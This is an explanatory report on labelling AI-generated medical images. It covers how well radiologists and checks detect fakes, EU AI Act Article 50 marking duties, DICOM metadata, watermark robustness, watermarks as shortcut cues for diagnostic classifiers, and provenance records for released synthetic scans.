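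Readers who know that some images are fake also doubt real ones. In *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), six readers of dental X-rays classified 68.5% of images correctly but labelled 38.9% of the real ones as generated. Radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) mistook real X-rays showing pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips for generated ones. A hospital that relied on its radiologists to spot generated images might therefore question real scans of its sicker patients.

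The larger problem is that generated scans are presumably rare in ordinary work. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 scans from outside, 10 of them generated, and its radiologists correctly identify 75% of the generated scans and 75% of the real ones. They would catch seven or eight generated scans and wrongly flag about 2,500 real ones.

Automated quality checks can't reliably identify generated images. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), between 53.1% and 92.1% of the generated chest X-rays passed such checks, depending on the generator and the check. Among those with a perfect quality score, results from a separate test for whether an image was generated covered almost the test's whole range, so it would catch some and miss others. Archives therefore need labels that don't depend on how an image looks.

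### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image-generating systems to put a machine-readable mark on their output and give people a way to detect it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. Providers that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Nobody has to label images generated before 2 August 2026, including those in the RoentGen-v2 collection.

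Whether the duty reaches images used only to develop clinical AI is less clear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, offer three possible ways out, but none mentions training sets:

- **Research.** The Act excludes systems that exist only for scientific research and development, along with their output. A university that generates X-rays to study them is therefore exempt, but the exclusion ends if someone uses the images for another purpose.
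- **Images that only software reads.** The duty doesn't cover output that passes from machine to machine without any human seeing it. A company could argue that its training images fit this description, until a radiologist opens some to check the labels.
- **Internal business use.** Output needs no mark if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals at the provider and the user will see it, and nobody intends to share it outside. The Commission's examples include engineering designs, and it is hard to say whether an X-ray of an invented patient is similar enough.

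A company that generates images in-house and never releases them has a reasonable case for leaving them unmarked, but one that sells or publishes a collection made with a commercial generator probably does not. Before the guidelines came out, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) complained in *Transparency as Architecture* that developers had to make costly decisions about labelling training data without clear legal direction, a problem the guidelines have only partly fixed.

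Releasing an image generator as open source doesn't exempt it from the marking duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. But Article 50 applies to complete systems, so a hospital that publishes only the trained model may have no duty to mark anything, although the Commission encourages it to do so. Whether a partly synthetic scan needs a mark depends on what was changed. Image reconstruction inside a medical device needs no mark, nor does a heatmap drawn over a scan. Inserting an object that changes the image's meaning does require one, and this seems to cover adding a generated nodule to a real chest CT.

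Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deepfake" to label it visibly. Whether an image is a deepfake depends partly on whether the audience would take it for real. An X-ray in a collection titled "synthetic" probably isn't a deepfake, but the same X-ray sent to an insurer as evidence would be.

### Image files, datasets and journals

Apart from Article 50, most rules on labelling generated images are advisory. Hospitals store scans in DICOM files, which combine the picture with a header listing details such as the patient's name, the scanner and the date. The DICOM standard includes a "Synthetic Data" field, which records whether any of the content is artificial. Filling it in is optional, so a blank field doesn't show that a scan is real.

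The STANDING Together recommendations and the comprehension criterion in the FDA scientists' scorecard support clear dataset documentation, but neither is binding. Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires records of where data came from, won't apply to medical devices before August 2028.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that journals require authors to disclose any use of AI, including image generators, in producing their work. The recommendation binds authors only if their journal adopts it. Elsevier, which publishes *The Lancet*, generally bans AI-generated figures but allows them if the generator is part of the research method and the authors describe how they used it. These disclosures let readers of a paper identify the generated images, but they don't help someone who later finds one of the image files without the paper.

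### How marks work and how they disappear

A label can be stored in an image's metadata or embedded in the picture itself. Metadata labels include DICOM fields and content credentials, which are cryptographically signed records of how a file was made and edited. Metadata can hold a lot of detail, but it is easily lost. Converting a DICOM file to PNG or JPEG, as developers often do before training, discards most of the header. Software that removes patients' names may also delete the field that marks an image as synthetic. Wu and colleagues note that file conversion or a screenshot can also strip a content credential.

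A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can read but people usually can't see. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* distinguishes robust watermarks, which survive changes such as compression, from fragile ones, which break if anyone alters the image. A robust watermark suits a generated scan because the label should stay, while a fragile one suits a real scan because a broken mark reveals tampering.

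Many watermarks carry a short message in binary digits. Suppose a generator's message has 32 digits and the detector accepts any image in which at least 28 match. If an unmarked scan gives random digits, the chance that it passes is

$$\sum_{i=28}^{32}\binom{32}{i}\frac{1}{2^{32}}\approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. In an archive of a million real scans, the detector would wrongly flag about ten. A stricter threshold would flag fewer, but it would also miss more generated images whose marks had suffered some damage. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) treats a very low rate of false alarms as the most important requirement for anyone who filters generated images out of training sets.

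Schmitt and colleagues point out that compression, resizing, cropping and format conversion can all damage a watermark, and developers routinely do all four. *X-Mark* (2026) tested several marks on chest X-rays. After the images were shrunk, one mark worked only 16.81% of the time, and two others survived only with patterns large enough to notice. *CLaW* (2026) describes a newer design in which the generator checks its watermark while making the image and strengthens the mark if it is hard to read. Some people will also remove marks on purpose, and Wu and colleagues cite a method for doing so.

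### A watermark as a false sign of disease

The main technical objection to watermarks is that a clinical AI model might learn to detect the mark instead of the disease. Suppose a company has 9,000 real X-rays of healthy chests and 1,000 that show pneumonia, and adds 8,000 generated X-rays with pneumonia, all watermarked. A model that labelled an image as pneumonia only when it found the watermark would be right about 17,000 of the 18,000 images, or 94%, but would miss all 1,000 real cases of pneumonia.

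Models can learn to classify images by a watermark instead of by their content. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained a model to tell horses from zebras and watermarked a growing share of the training images. In the extreme case, the model called every watermarked image a zebra and every unmarked one a horse.

*X-Mark* provides the closest medical evidence. It marks images in a way that models will learn, so that the owner of a dataset can prove somebody trained a model on it. The researchers marked a tenth of the chest X-rays and linked the mark to the label "no finding". With their method and several others, the mark triggered that answer every time. They suggest that chest X-rays suit this technique because they look so alike. But neither experiment tested an ordinary watermark, which only records an image's origin and may be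 much harder for a model to learn.

The danger arises when the mark is correlated with the diagnosis. If pneumonia is equally common in marked and unmarked images, the mark doesn't help a classifier predict who has it. Peng and colleagues generated both the healthy and the diseased X-rays for their pneumonia classifier, so a watermark on all of them couldn't have helped it tell the two apart.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of a dataset, a marked one for people and an unmarked one for training. This prevents a disease detector from learning the watermark as a cue, but it creates a large set of unmarked fakes that could leak. It also leaves any other traces of the generator, such as a slight haze, which the detector could learn just as easily. A company would do better to generate healthy chests as well as diseased ones, then test the detector on real X-rays with and without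 the watermark. If adding the watermark changes the diagnoses, the detector is relying on it.

### A record from source scans to released images

A label can show that an image is generated, but a separate record is needed to show whose scans the generator was trained on. The hospital that trained the generator is the natural choice to keep this record because it already holds the source scans. It could list the scans used to train each version of the generator. For each released image, it could record an identifying number, the generator version, the prompt, the results of any check for replicas and the names of the organisations that received the image.

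The record can't show which source scan produced a particular image, because every scan in the training set influences the generator. If someone reports a possible replica, the hospital would use the record to find the right generator version and compare the image with the scans behind it. It could then:

- identify the patient and decide whether it has to tell her
- ask everyone who received the image to delete it
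- check other images from the same version for more replicas
- stop using that version, or retrain it

The same record would help if a patient withdrew consent, since the hospital could see which versions had learned from her scans.

If anyone can download the images without registering, the hospital can't trace who has them. Registering users would fix that, but it would make the images less convenient to get. *CLaW* can put a different watermark in each user's images, and a hospital could do the same to find out which company had leaked a replica.

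The part of the record that names patients is personal data and should stay in the hospital. Companies need only the image number and the generator version, and the watermark should hold nothing about the patient. With a general-purpose generator such as Nano Banana, only its developer could keep the full record. A company using the generator could keep its prompts, the dates and the model's version, which would show that an image was generated but not whether it copied someone's scan.

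Hospitals can also authenticate real scans. RSNA's press release recommends that scanners attach a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, to each image when they take it. Wu and colleagues want hospitals to keep secure links between each scan, the machine that took it and the patient's record. This would protect patients' records even from fakes whose makers never meant to mark them. It wouldn't help with decades of older scans that have no signature.

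### Tests of whether labels last

Wu and colleagues want developers to publish how often their labels survive and how many images they tested. For medical images, a useful test would put several thousand marked generated scans, along with real ones, through the steps that developers and hospitals use: removing identifiers, converting from DICOM to PNG, shrinking, cropping, compressing, and importing the result into another hospital's system. Testers would check the metadata and the watermark after each step. If all of 3,000 marked images still had a readable label at the end, the true rate of loss would probably be below 0.1%. Measuring false alarms would take far more real scans, because a few thousand would be too few to detect a rate of 1 in 100,000.

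To learn what people do with the files, which a laboratory test can't show, auditors could pick a widely copied release, find the public collections that reused it a year or two later, and count how many of the reused images still had a label that a new user would find. With permission, they could also send marked scans to hospitals' import desks and to journals, and count how many recipients noticed the marks.
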